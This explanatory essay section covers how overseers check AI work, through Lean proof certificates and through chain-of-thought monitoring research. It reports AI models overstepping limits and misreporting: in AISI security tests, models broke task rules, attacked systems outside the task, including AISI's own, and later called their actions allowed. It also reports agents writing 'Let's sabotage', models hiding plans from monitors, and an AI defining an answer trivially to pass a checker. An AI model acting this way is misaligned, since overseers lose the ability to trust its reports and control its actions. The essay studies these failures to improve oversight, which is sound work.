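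### The paper beside the proof

Most readers will read the paper in ordinary language rather than the Lean code, and the two may contain different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a simple example. The task is to show that this expression is never negative when x is at least −1:

```
p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1
```

GPT-6 Astra was given an incorrect proof and asked to write its argument in Lean. The proof factored a polynomial p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because this product equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and the kernel accepted its proof, but the argument the model was asked to formalize is still wrong.

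Bastounis and colleagues point out that the usual procedure allows the Lean code to differ from the original argument. The model revises the code until the kernel accepts it, and no step compares the code with the argument. If the argument is wrong, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. To bound m derivatives of one function, a lemma in the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. The paper therefore makes a stronger claim there than the code proves. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different methods. They don't say that the paper is wrong, but they do say that the Lean code doesn't show it to be correct.

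This makes little difference to someone who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true. It matters to someone who reuses the lemma with m + 4, or who studies the paper to learn why the theorem holds. Like a chain of thought shown with an answer, the paper may give a plausible account that doesn't faithfully describe the proof the kernel checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do that task in every case, so their argument rules out a translator that always works, though a careful reader can still compare a single formal statement with the claim it is meant to express.

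### What people still have to read

A Xena Project post proposes four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Software can mostly answer the last three, although it may need a large machine. When the post's author tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

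A person has to answer the first question, and how much they must read varies enormously. A Lean expert can read the two-line version of Fermat's theorem and notice the missing condition. But some of what mathematicians work with is still not in Lean's main library, Mathlib, whose definitions experts have checked. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of Lean outside Mathlib.

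Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem lists all of them, including exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The company Axiom had an AI system prove it in Lean. The crucial definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the Xena Project hadn't heard of anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The project considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is evidence against a definition that leaves out a real group, since that would make the list incomplete and the theorem false. But if the theorem says only that every such group is on the list, a definition that added something extra would leave it true, so the proof wouldn't reveal that mistake.

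A smaller audit shows that mistakes tend to survive in the descriptions of proofs. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own website, which AI models write. Six kernels accepted every file, and two files needed easy fixes to compile under the newest version of Lean. But thirteen statements on the web pages overstated what the files prove, and the review left another twenty for later. AI agents did much of this reading, so the count may be wrong.

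Mathematicians disagree about how fast to formalize mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but are deeply concerned about calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They think rushing would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. One risk is that later proofs will rely on definitions that nobody has read. De Moura reports that Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, that one AI-generated library already has over 3 million, and that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion.

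In their manual, Lean's developers treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious, and they offer a partial remedy. The overseer writes a challenge file that contains the statement without a proof. The AI submits a solution, and a tool called comparator checks that it proves exactly the same statement, with the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. This prevents the AI from changing the claim unnoticed, but the tool can't check whether the overseer stated the claim correctly.

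The protection is weaker if the challenge leaves a definition for the AI to fill in, as in "find all numbers with this property". According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator then checks the definition's type along with the axioms and the proof. An AI could define the answer as "the set of all numbers with this property" and prove that this is correct without working out which numbers those are.

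### A model that only chooses the steps

Most AI systems for Lean write the text of the proof. Zhou and Li (2026), in *SCOPE*, built one in which the model writes no text. A very small language model, with 135 million parameters, receives the problem as a structured list of numbers and picks one of 194 operations and its arguments. A calculation engine carries out the operation in exact arithmetic and returns the result, and the model picks again. After five to nine steps, a fixed program converts the sequence of operations into a Lean proof, which Lean's kernel checks.

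One of their problems is to prove an inequality with six variables. With everything moved to one side, the steps look like this:

```
goal:    v² + 2u² + 2w² + z² − 2yv + y² + 2x²
         + 4v − 12u − 4w − 4z − 4y − 8x + 64 ≥ 0
step 1:  remove (y − v − 2)²
step 2:  remove 2(w − 1)²
step 3:  remove 2(u − 3)²
step 4:  remove (z − 2)²
step 5:  remove 2(x − 2)²
step 6:  28 is left, which is positive
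```

Squares are never negative, so the whole expression is at least 28. The model chose which squares to remove, and the engine calculated what was left each time.

SCOPE proved 191 of 218 test problems. When an earlier version wrote the proofs as text, Lean accepted none of them, although the model had chosen every step correctly for 117 problems. On similar problems it had copied each number correctly about 79% of the time, and a proof contained about 15 numbers, so it had about a 3% chance of copying them all correctly. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a model about 50 times larger, proved 18. Zhou and Li acknowledge that the DeepSeek model had no calculation engine, so the comparison doesn't show which model reasons better.

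The record of each step also helped improve the system. One version solved 117 problems and failed 101, and in every failure the first mistake came at the last step. The model had to classify the final remainder but was receiving the one from the step before. Correcting this raised the number solved to 191.

An overseer can rerun the engine, the conversion program and the kernel to recheck everything except why the network preferred one operation to another. This gap doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, because a bad choice can make SCOPE miss a proof but can't make it produce a false one.

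In exchange for machine-checked proof, SCOPE handles only a narrow range of problems. The researchers generated the test problems themselves, in three families of elementary mathematics. An extended version of SCOPE had operations for only 36% of the 132,378 usable problems in a public library. The system also doesn't face the hardest part of most audits, because its problems never start out in ordinary language.

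### Certificates for other kinds of work

A certificate is evidence that lets someone check a result without trusting whoever produced it. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes Lean proofs as certificates, with a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The case for demanding certificates from AI is that they work even if the AI is far more capable than its overseer or is trying to deceive its overseer. Lean's manual lists "unaligned AI" among the situations that call for its strictest checks.

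Software is the most promising area outside mathematics, because a program is already a formal object. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. The most basic requirement for such a library is easy to write down:

```
for every file f:   decompress(compress(f)) = f
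```

But a program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies it. Requiring every file to get smaller wouldn't work either, since no lossless method can shrink every file. Users want good compression of the files they actually have, and developers measure that with tests.

Larger programs have even more requirements that nobody has formalized. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging website written in Lean. Its author proved only a few properties and relied on ordinary test suites for the rest. The article concludes that such an app can be only "partly" correct by construction.

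The main objection to demanding certificates is that most of what people want from AI can't be stated formally. No one can prove as a theorem that an insurance claimant is credible or that a summary is fair. If regulators accepted only certified work, they would rule out most uses of AI, or encourage developers to prove something easy and advertise the whole system as verified.

The objection is right about whole tasks, but many tasks contain parts that can be stated formally. In the case of the imaginary refund agent, a developer could put ordinary code between the agent and the payment system, and prove that this code never sends a refund more than 30 days after the recorded purchase date. The guarantee would hold whatever the model wrote and whatever its reasons. The proof wouldn't show that the recorded date was right or that refusing a customer on day 31 was reasonable, so someone would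 still have to judge both.

It would therefore be sensible to ask for certificates of specific properties, stated briefly enough for the people who rely on them to read. It also matters who writes those statements. If the overseer writes the 30-day rule and the AI supplies the proof, the kernel can settle whether the rule holds. But if the AI also writes the rule, the overseer has to check that it matches the shop's policy, which the kernel can't check.

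## What can an overseer learn from reasoning text that a log leaves out?

An overseer can prove that a shop's agent never pays a refund after day 30 and still not know why it paid any particular refund. After an incident, the reason often matters most. For example, Anthropic's log recorded the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, but not why Claude sent it. If a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, an overseer can look there for the reason.

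### Purposes, doubts and rejected options

Suppose the refund agent opens a customer's full purchase history. It might be checking whether the customer has already received a refund for the same item, or it might be following an instruction that a fraudster hid in a message. The log entry is the same in both cases, but the reasoning before it may differ. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, quotes agents that wrote "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

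Reasoning text can also include things that never produce a log entry. An agent may consider two ways of doing a task and reject one, or remark that it isn't sure which date the refund policy counts from. Korbak and colleagues note that models pretending to have acceptable goals have often revealed this in their reasoning, which could alert an overseer before the model does anything wrong. Researchers have also used reasoning text to find faulty tests, such as those where a model remembered the answer or realized it was being tested.

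The reasoning text also comes before the action. Software can hold a tool call until a monitor approves it, but a single call may look harmless even if the plan behind it is harmful. A monitor that reads the plan can block the call, have the agent try something safer, or pass the case to a person.

A model's reasoning text can include plans its developers would object to. Korbak and colleagues explain that when training rewards only the final result, the reasoning can contain intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Reasoning from an ordinary chatbot prompted to think aloud is less trustworthy, because the chatbot has learned to make all its text look helpful and harmless.

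They say a model may also write out its plans from habit, even on tasks it could do without writing, and they call this a propensity to think out loud. They couldn't tell how much of the success of monitoring came from this habit and how much from the need for written steps on hard tasks. The difference matters more now that models can do harder problems without written steps, because the overseer depends more on a habit that could change.

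*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, found that monitors with access to the reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer could therefore make monitoring easier without losing capability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, though this uses more computation. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped.

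Experts still disagree about how much developers can achieve by watching actions alone. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarizes a May 2026 report based on 25 expert interviews. Some developers hope to prevent harm by blocking or undoing suspicious actions, whatever the model's motives. Others want evidence about the model itself before they deploy it. Reasoning text matters more to the second group, though the first group can also use it to decide which actions to block.

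### Why incomplete text can still help

An explanation can be useful to a monitor even if it isn't faithful, as long as it predicts what the agent will do. If an agent writes that it will delete a failing test and then does so, a monitor that read the sentence could have stopped the deletion, whether or not the sentence helped cause it.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability therefore depends on who is monitoring the system as well as on the system itself. A monitor might catch a plan to delete tests but miss a subtle mistake in a legal argument, even if the model wrote both down equally clearly.

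Reasoning text can help an overseer find violations even if it doesn't reveal all of them. Suppose an agent deliberately breaks a rule in 10 of 1,000 runs and writes down its plan in 6 of those 10. A monitor reads the text and flags those 6 runs along with 20 innocent ones. The overseer can then find more than half of the violations by reviewing 26 runs instead of 1,000. But 4 violations remain among the 974 unflagged runs, so not being flagged lowers a run's chance of containing a violation only from 1% to about 0.4%.

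Korbak and colleagues also argue that where a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but can't by itself provide strong evidence of safety. The 20 false alarms may not matter much, because software can often have the agent try again.

### What the text contains and what a monitor extracts

A monitor can miss something because the text doesn't contain it or because the monitor fails to recognize it. Anwar and colleagues, who designed the mutual-information reward, separate these mathematically. As before, Q is the question, C the reasoning, A the output and Y the property the overseer cares about, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They start with an ideal monitor, which makes the best possible use of what it reads, and limit how much it can gain from the reasoning:

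```
gain = accuracy with Q and C − accuracy with Q alone
gain ≤ sqrt( 2 × I(Y; C | Q) )
```

I(Y; C | Q) is the information that the reasoning adds about Y, measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the reasoning adds 0.005 nats, the gain is at most the square root of 0.01, or 10 percentage points, however good the monitor is. The actual gain may be smaller than the limit, and above half a nat the limit exceeds 100 points, so it no longer rules anything out.

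Real monitors do worse than the ideal one, and a second formula limits the shortfall:

```
shortfall ≤ sqrt( 2 × (information gap + elicitation error) )
```

The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning. For example, the monitor may miss that a passage describes deleting a test. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor would judge the output even if it were given the exact output. For example, it may detect that a test was deleted but classify the deletion as normal.

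Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be a larger problem than the information gap for current models, which mostly write in ordinary language. A developer could reduce elicitation error by using a more capable monitor or letting the monitor reason for longer. The information gap disappears if the model monitors itself, because it predicts its own output perfectly, but self-monitoring wouldn't help if the model misjudges what is acceptable.

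This theory compares the reasoning with the question alone, but an overseer with a log also has the output. In the theory, Y depends only on the question and the output, so an overseer who judges both perfectly learns nothing more about Y from the reasoning. The reasoning is useful when the output doesn't exist yet or is too hard to judge. It may also help with properties the theory doesn't cover because the output doesn't determine them, such as the motive behind the false police tip.

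### Legibility and coverage

Developers would like to know whether a model's reasoning is getting harder to monitor without staging every kind of misbehaviour. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed two cheaper measures, each with a score from 0 to 4:

- **Legibility** is whether the user could follow the reasoning. It has to be in the user's own language, but it doesn't have to be correct.
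- **Coverage** is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would have needed to reach the same answer.

The lego chain would score well on legibility, because anyone can follow its sums, but badly on coverage, because no line leads to its answer of 0. A perfect proof written in Chinese for someone who asked in English would score badly on legibility but well on coverage.

The Google DeepMind researchers chose these measures over faithfulness because nobody can read a network's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. They would exclude the lego chain because they grade only hard problems, where the model probably needed to write out its reasoning, and only correct answers, so that a confused attempt doesn't count as concealment.

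Another language model does the grading. To test it, the researchers took good reasoning and damaged it, for example by replacing words with nonsense or removing an important step, and the relevant score fell as it should. They then applied the measures to five models, with full marks converted to 100%:

| Model | Legibility (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
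| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

The few low scores had recognizable causes. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese, and GPT-OSS-120B sometimes gave a solution that its reasoning never mentioned.

All five models date from 2025, and problems that required written reasoning then may not require it now. High coverage means that a reader could get from the text to the answer, but the model may have reached the answer another way. Emmons and colleagues recommend the measures as an early warning for ordinary use, but say these measures can't replace tests against a model that is trying to evade its monitor.

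### Four properties that can come apart

Legibility and coverage concern the text, so a monitor can still fail on a text that scores perfectly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers often prove one thing about reasoning text and claim another. They separate four properties:

| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
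|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can the overseer get the reasoning? | Access to the text |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the answer? | Measurements of the network and experiments that alter it |
| Behavioral monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the property of interest? | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a simple baseline |
| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers find a compact part of the network that controls the behaviour? | Changes to that part that alter the behaviour predictably |

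They ran two studies to show that evidence for one property doesn't establish another. In the first, three open-weight models analysed code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models marked each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, so they were in a far better position to judge than most monitors are.

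A security-trained member of the team had marked the same analyses. The table compares the jury with a rule that calls every analysis correct:

| Model that wrote the analyses | Jury agreed with the human (%) | Always "correct" (%) | Incorrect analyses that the jury marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 42 | 53 | 4 of 16 |
| QwQ-32B | 56 | 65 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 55 | 62 | 0 of 8 |

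The jury recognized only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses, marking 27 as partially correct and 3 as fully correct. It rejected almost everything under a stricter marking scheme that required quoted code as evidence.

In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a model's coherent but wrong explanation that null characters in the middle of a string would make a program reserve too little memory. In C, a null character marks the end of a string. The function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop there, so the measured length matches what they copy.

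The task was hard for people too, but less so. A second expert marked the DeepSeek-14B analyses using the same material as the jury. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 between the two experts and about 0.15 between the jury and either expert.

These results probably understate how well such a jury would do in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues chose cases with many monitor errors. When the only choice is between correct and not correct, the jury slightly beats the simple rule on all three models, though the differences could be due to chance. A jury with one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better on this two-way choice, with 71% against 53% for DeepSeek-14B. Google's model returned usable votes on only about a quarter of those cases.

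This looks like what Anwar and colleagues call elicitation error. The jurors misjudged the output even though they could see it and didn't have to infer it from the reasoning, so their failure isn't evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful. Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the reasoning reflected the computation. When they suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is modest evidence that the signal affects the answer, and they don't present it as proof of faithfulness.

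The study asked the jury to judge technical correctness. A monitor that does this poorly could still be good at recognizing a plan to break a rule. But a monitor has to understand the work to notice some misconduct, such as when an agent deliberately adds a security flaw and describes it as a fix.

### A monitor that could have skipped the reasoning

The second study used planted hints, a common method in tests of faithfulness. DeepSeek-14B answered 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option. In 48 cases, it answered correctly without the remark but chose the professor's option with it. In one, a question about Pope Urban II's interest in Jerusalem, the remark changed the model's answer from pilgrimage to trade routes.

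Li and colleagues gave a GPT-5.4 monitor 22 cases, each with the question, reasoning, final answer and correct answer. In half of them, the monitored model had switched to the professor's wrong answer, and in the rest it had answered correctly. The monitor classified all 22 cases correctly, but it could have done so without the reasoning, by comparing the final answer with the correct one.

An overseer usually has no answer key, and the study didn't test whether the reasoning would have helped without one. The reasoning might have helped, since 73% of the reasoning texts in the selected cases mentioned the professor.

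The researchers also tried seven ways of finding the part of the network through which the professor's opinion influenced the answer. They copied internal values from a run without the hint into a run with it, to see whether the model would favor the right answer again. None of the tests isolated a compact mechanism. The mechanism may be spread across the network, or the methods may have been too weak to find it. Either way, the researchers could not tell from the monitor's perfect score how the model had reached its answers.

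Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about reasoning text should list the links the claim depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their example, a university audits a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. On their evidence, the university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases. It could assume only provisionally that an answer is based on the stated reasoning, until someone edits the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. It shouldn't show students the reasoning as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

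Li and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better than their jury, but a better monitor still wouldn't show that the reasoning is faithful. Once monitors outperform people, researchers can't measure how good they are by their agreement with people. They would need another source of truth, such as running the supposed attack to see whether it works. The overseer would then be relying on an executed step to check whether the written ones can be trusted.

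### What models did and what they said about it

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI compared models' actions, reasoning and later statements in its own security tests. The tasks require a model to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, and each task has rules about what the model may attack. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model broke those rules to get the answer, but did not assume that the model meant to deceive anyone.

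Every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat. The rate didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that the details of training matter more than raw ability. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that weren't part of the task.

AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They didn't reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but called it allowed. It may have sincerely misunderstood the rules, but an overseer can't tell from its answer. An overseer can at least use the log to establish what the model did before arguing about whether the rules permitted it.

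The reasoning written before the action was also incomplete, because models often cheated without discussing it there. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action, because it sets the length of its own reasoning at each step. The overseer then has nothing to read, which is a different problem from a misleading explanation.

When models did discuss cheating, their reasoning text could show that they had recognized the problem, which a log of their actions would not. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it anyway. Knowing this helps in choosing a remedy, because clearer rules may help a model that misunderstood them but are less likely to help one that understood and carried on.

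AISI found the cheating with an automated monitor that reads both reasoning and actions. The monitor would miss cheating that left no recognizable trace in either, and AISI treats its totals as minimums. In the most striking case, a configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert, so ordinary monitoring of actions was enough to detect it.

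### How well people find the errors

People still have to check what automated monitors flag, and reading reasoning text is slow. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in an example. Several complained that the text was too long and lacked a summary. Four had trouble tracing conclusions back to their premises, because the model corrected itself, branched off or revised earlier steps. Some searched the web to check individual claims.

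Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, planted errors in solutions to GSM8K word problems, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step, and measured how often people found them. Each of 125 participants reviewed ten solutions in one of four formats, decided whether each was correct, and pointed to the faulty step if it wasn't.

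| Format | Error detection rate (%) | Average time per solution (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 | 64.7 |
| Interactive text, one step at a time | 80.6 | about 60 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5 | about 60 |
| Interactive graph of the steps | 85.6 | 57.9 |

With plain text, people missed more than a quarter of the errors in grade-school problems with four to seven steps. The graph cut the misses nearly in half, and people worked slightly faster with it.

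The study doesn't show that code is easier to audit than prose, because the three new formats also had navigation buttons, coloured numbers and a problem summary that the plain text lacked. Interactive text brought most of the improvement, and pseudo-code added only about two points. The pseudo-code was also only a way to display written steps. No interpreter ran it, so participants had to find the errors themselves, including some that rerunning a real program might have exposed.

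Real reviews are harder in at least two ways. Nine in ten of the solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error, but a reviewer who expects most work to be right may look less carefully. Real reasoning is also much longer. At the plain-text rate of about 12 seconds per step, reviewing 100 steps would take 20 minutes, even if the later steps were no harder to follow than the first.

For chains of that length, Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a tool that shows how steps depend on each other and flags possible errors. Suppose a model reasons that the Hubble telescope was launched in 1992 and therefore subtracts 1992 from 2025 to find its age. A web search can show that the launch was in 1990, and a solver can confirm that the subtraction follows from the date the model gave. The reviewer then knows that the mistake lies in the date and has carried over into the result.

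In interviews, 16 users found ReasonDiag helpful for understanding reasoning and tracing errors to their causes. A language model infers how the steps connect, as in LEDGER's graph of an agent's session, so reviewers still need access to the original text. ReasonDiag also flags a claim when sources conflict or when it finds no sources, which catches more errors but leaves the reviewer to dismiss the false alarms.

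### When the provider shows only a summary

Many overseers can't get the original reasoning text because chat services such as ChatGPT often summarize it or hide parts of it. Li and colleagues distinguish the network's internal values, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation that reaches the user. Each stage can lose information that a monitor needs.

The refund agent might write that the purchase was 28 days ago, raise the question of whether the policy counts from purchase or delivery, find nothing about it, and assume purchase. A summary might read, "Confirmed that the purchase falls within the 30-day window." This presents an assumption as confirmed and leaves out the uncertainty and the alternative start date, which were the most useful parts for an auditor.

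Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove hesitation, backtracking and corrections from the reasoning, and make it look more coherent than it was. They add that a final explanation may differ even more from the original, because its writer may be aiming for clarity, compliance with company policy or persuasion. They infer this from how summaries work and didn't measure how often it happens.

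Lack of access to models' raw reasoning already limits research. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it didn't have their full reasoning. Emmons and colleagues likewise tested only models whose raw reasoning they could read. An outsider with only summaries can't repeat either analysis or tell whether the reasoning was as tidy as its summary.

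Korbak and colleagues worry that publishing all raw reasoning would put companies under pressure to train it to avoid embarrassment and legal trouble. They make no recommendation for or against publication. Giving auditors the raw text under an agreement, and everyone else summaries, would ease that pressure while keeping the evidence available for audits.

### Why developers shouldn't train reasoning to look good

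Models under pressure from monitors can learn to leave things out of their reasoning, so researchers advise developers not to reward reasoning for looking good. Developers can also create this pressure unintentionally. If people who rate a model's answers can also read its reasoning, their preferences may influence later training even when that training never scores the reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability during training, publish the results, and consider returning to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to monitor. Going back may mean giving up a more capable model, but keeping the later version would weaken the safety arguments of companies that rely on monitoring. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, the documents in which the company argues that a system is safe enough to train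 or use.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body for the leading AI developers, allows that supervising the reasoning directly might be the right approach even if it makes the text less useful for monitoring. A model that learned to reason more safely might justify that loss. But its developers couldn't treat safer-looking reasoning as evidence that the training had worked. They would have to check the model's behavior, including in situations where it has no reason to expect a check.
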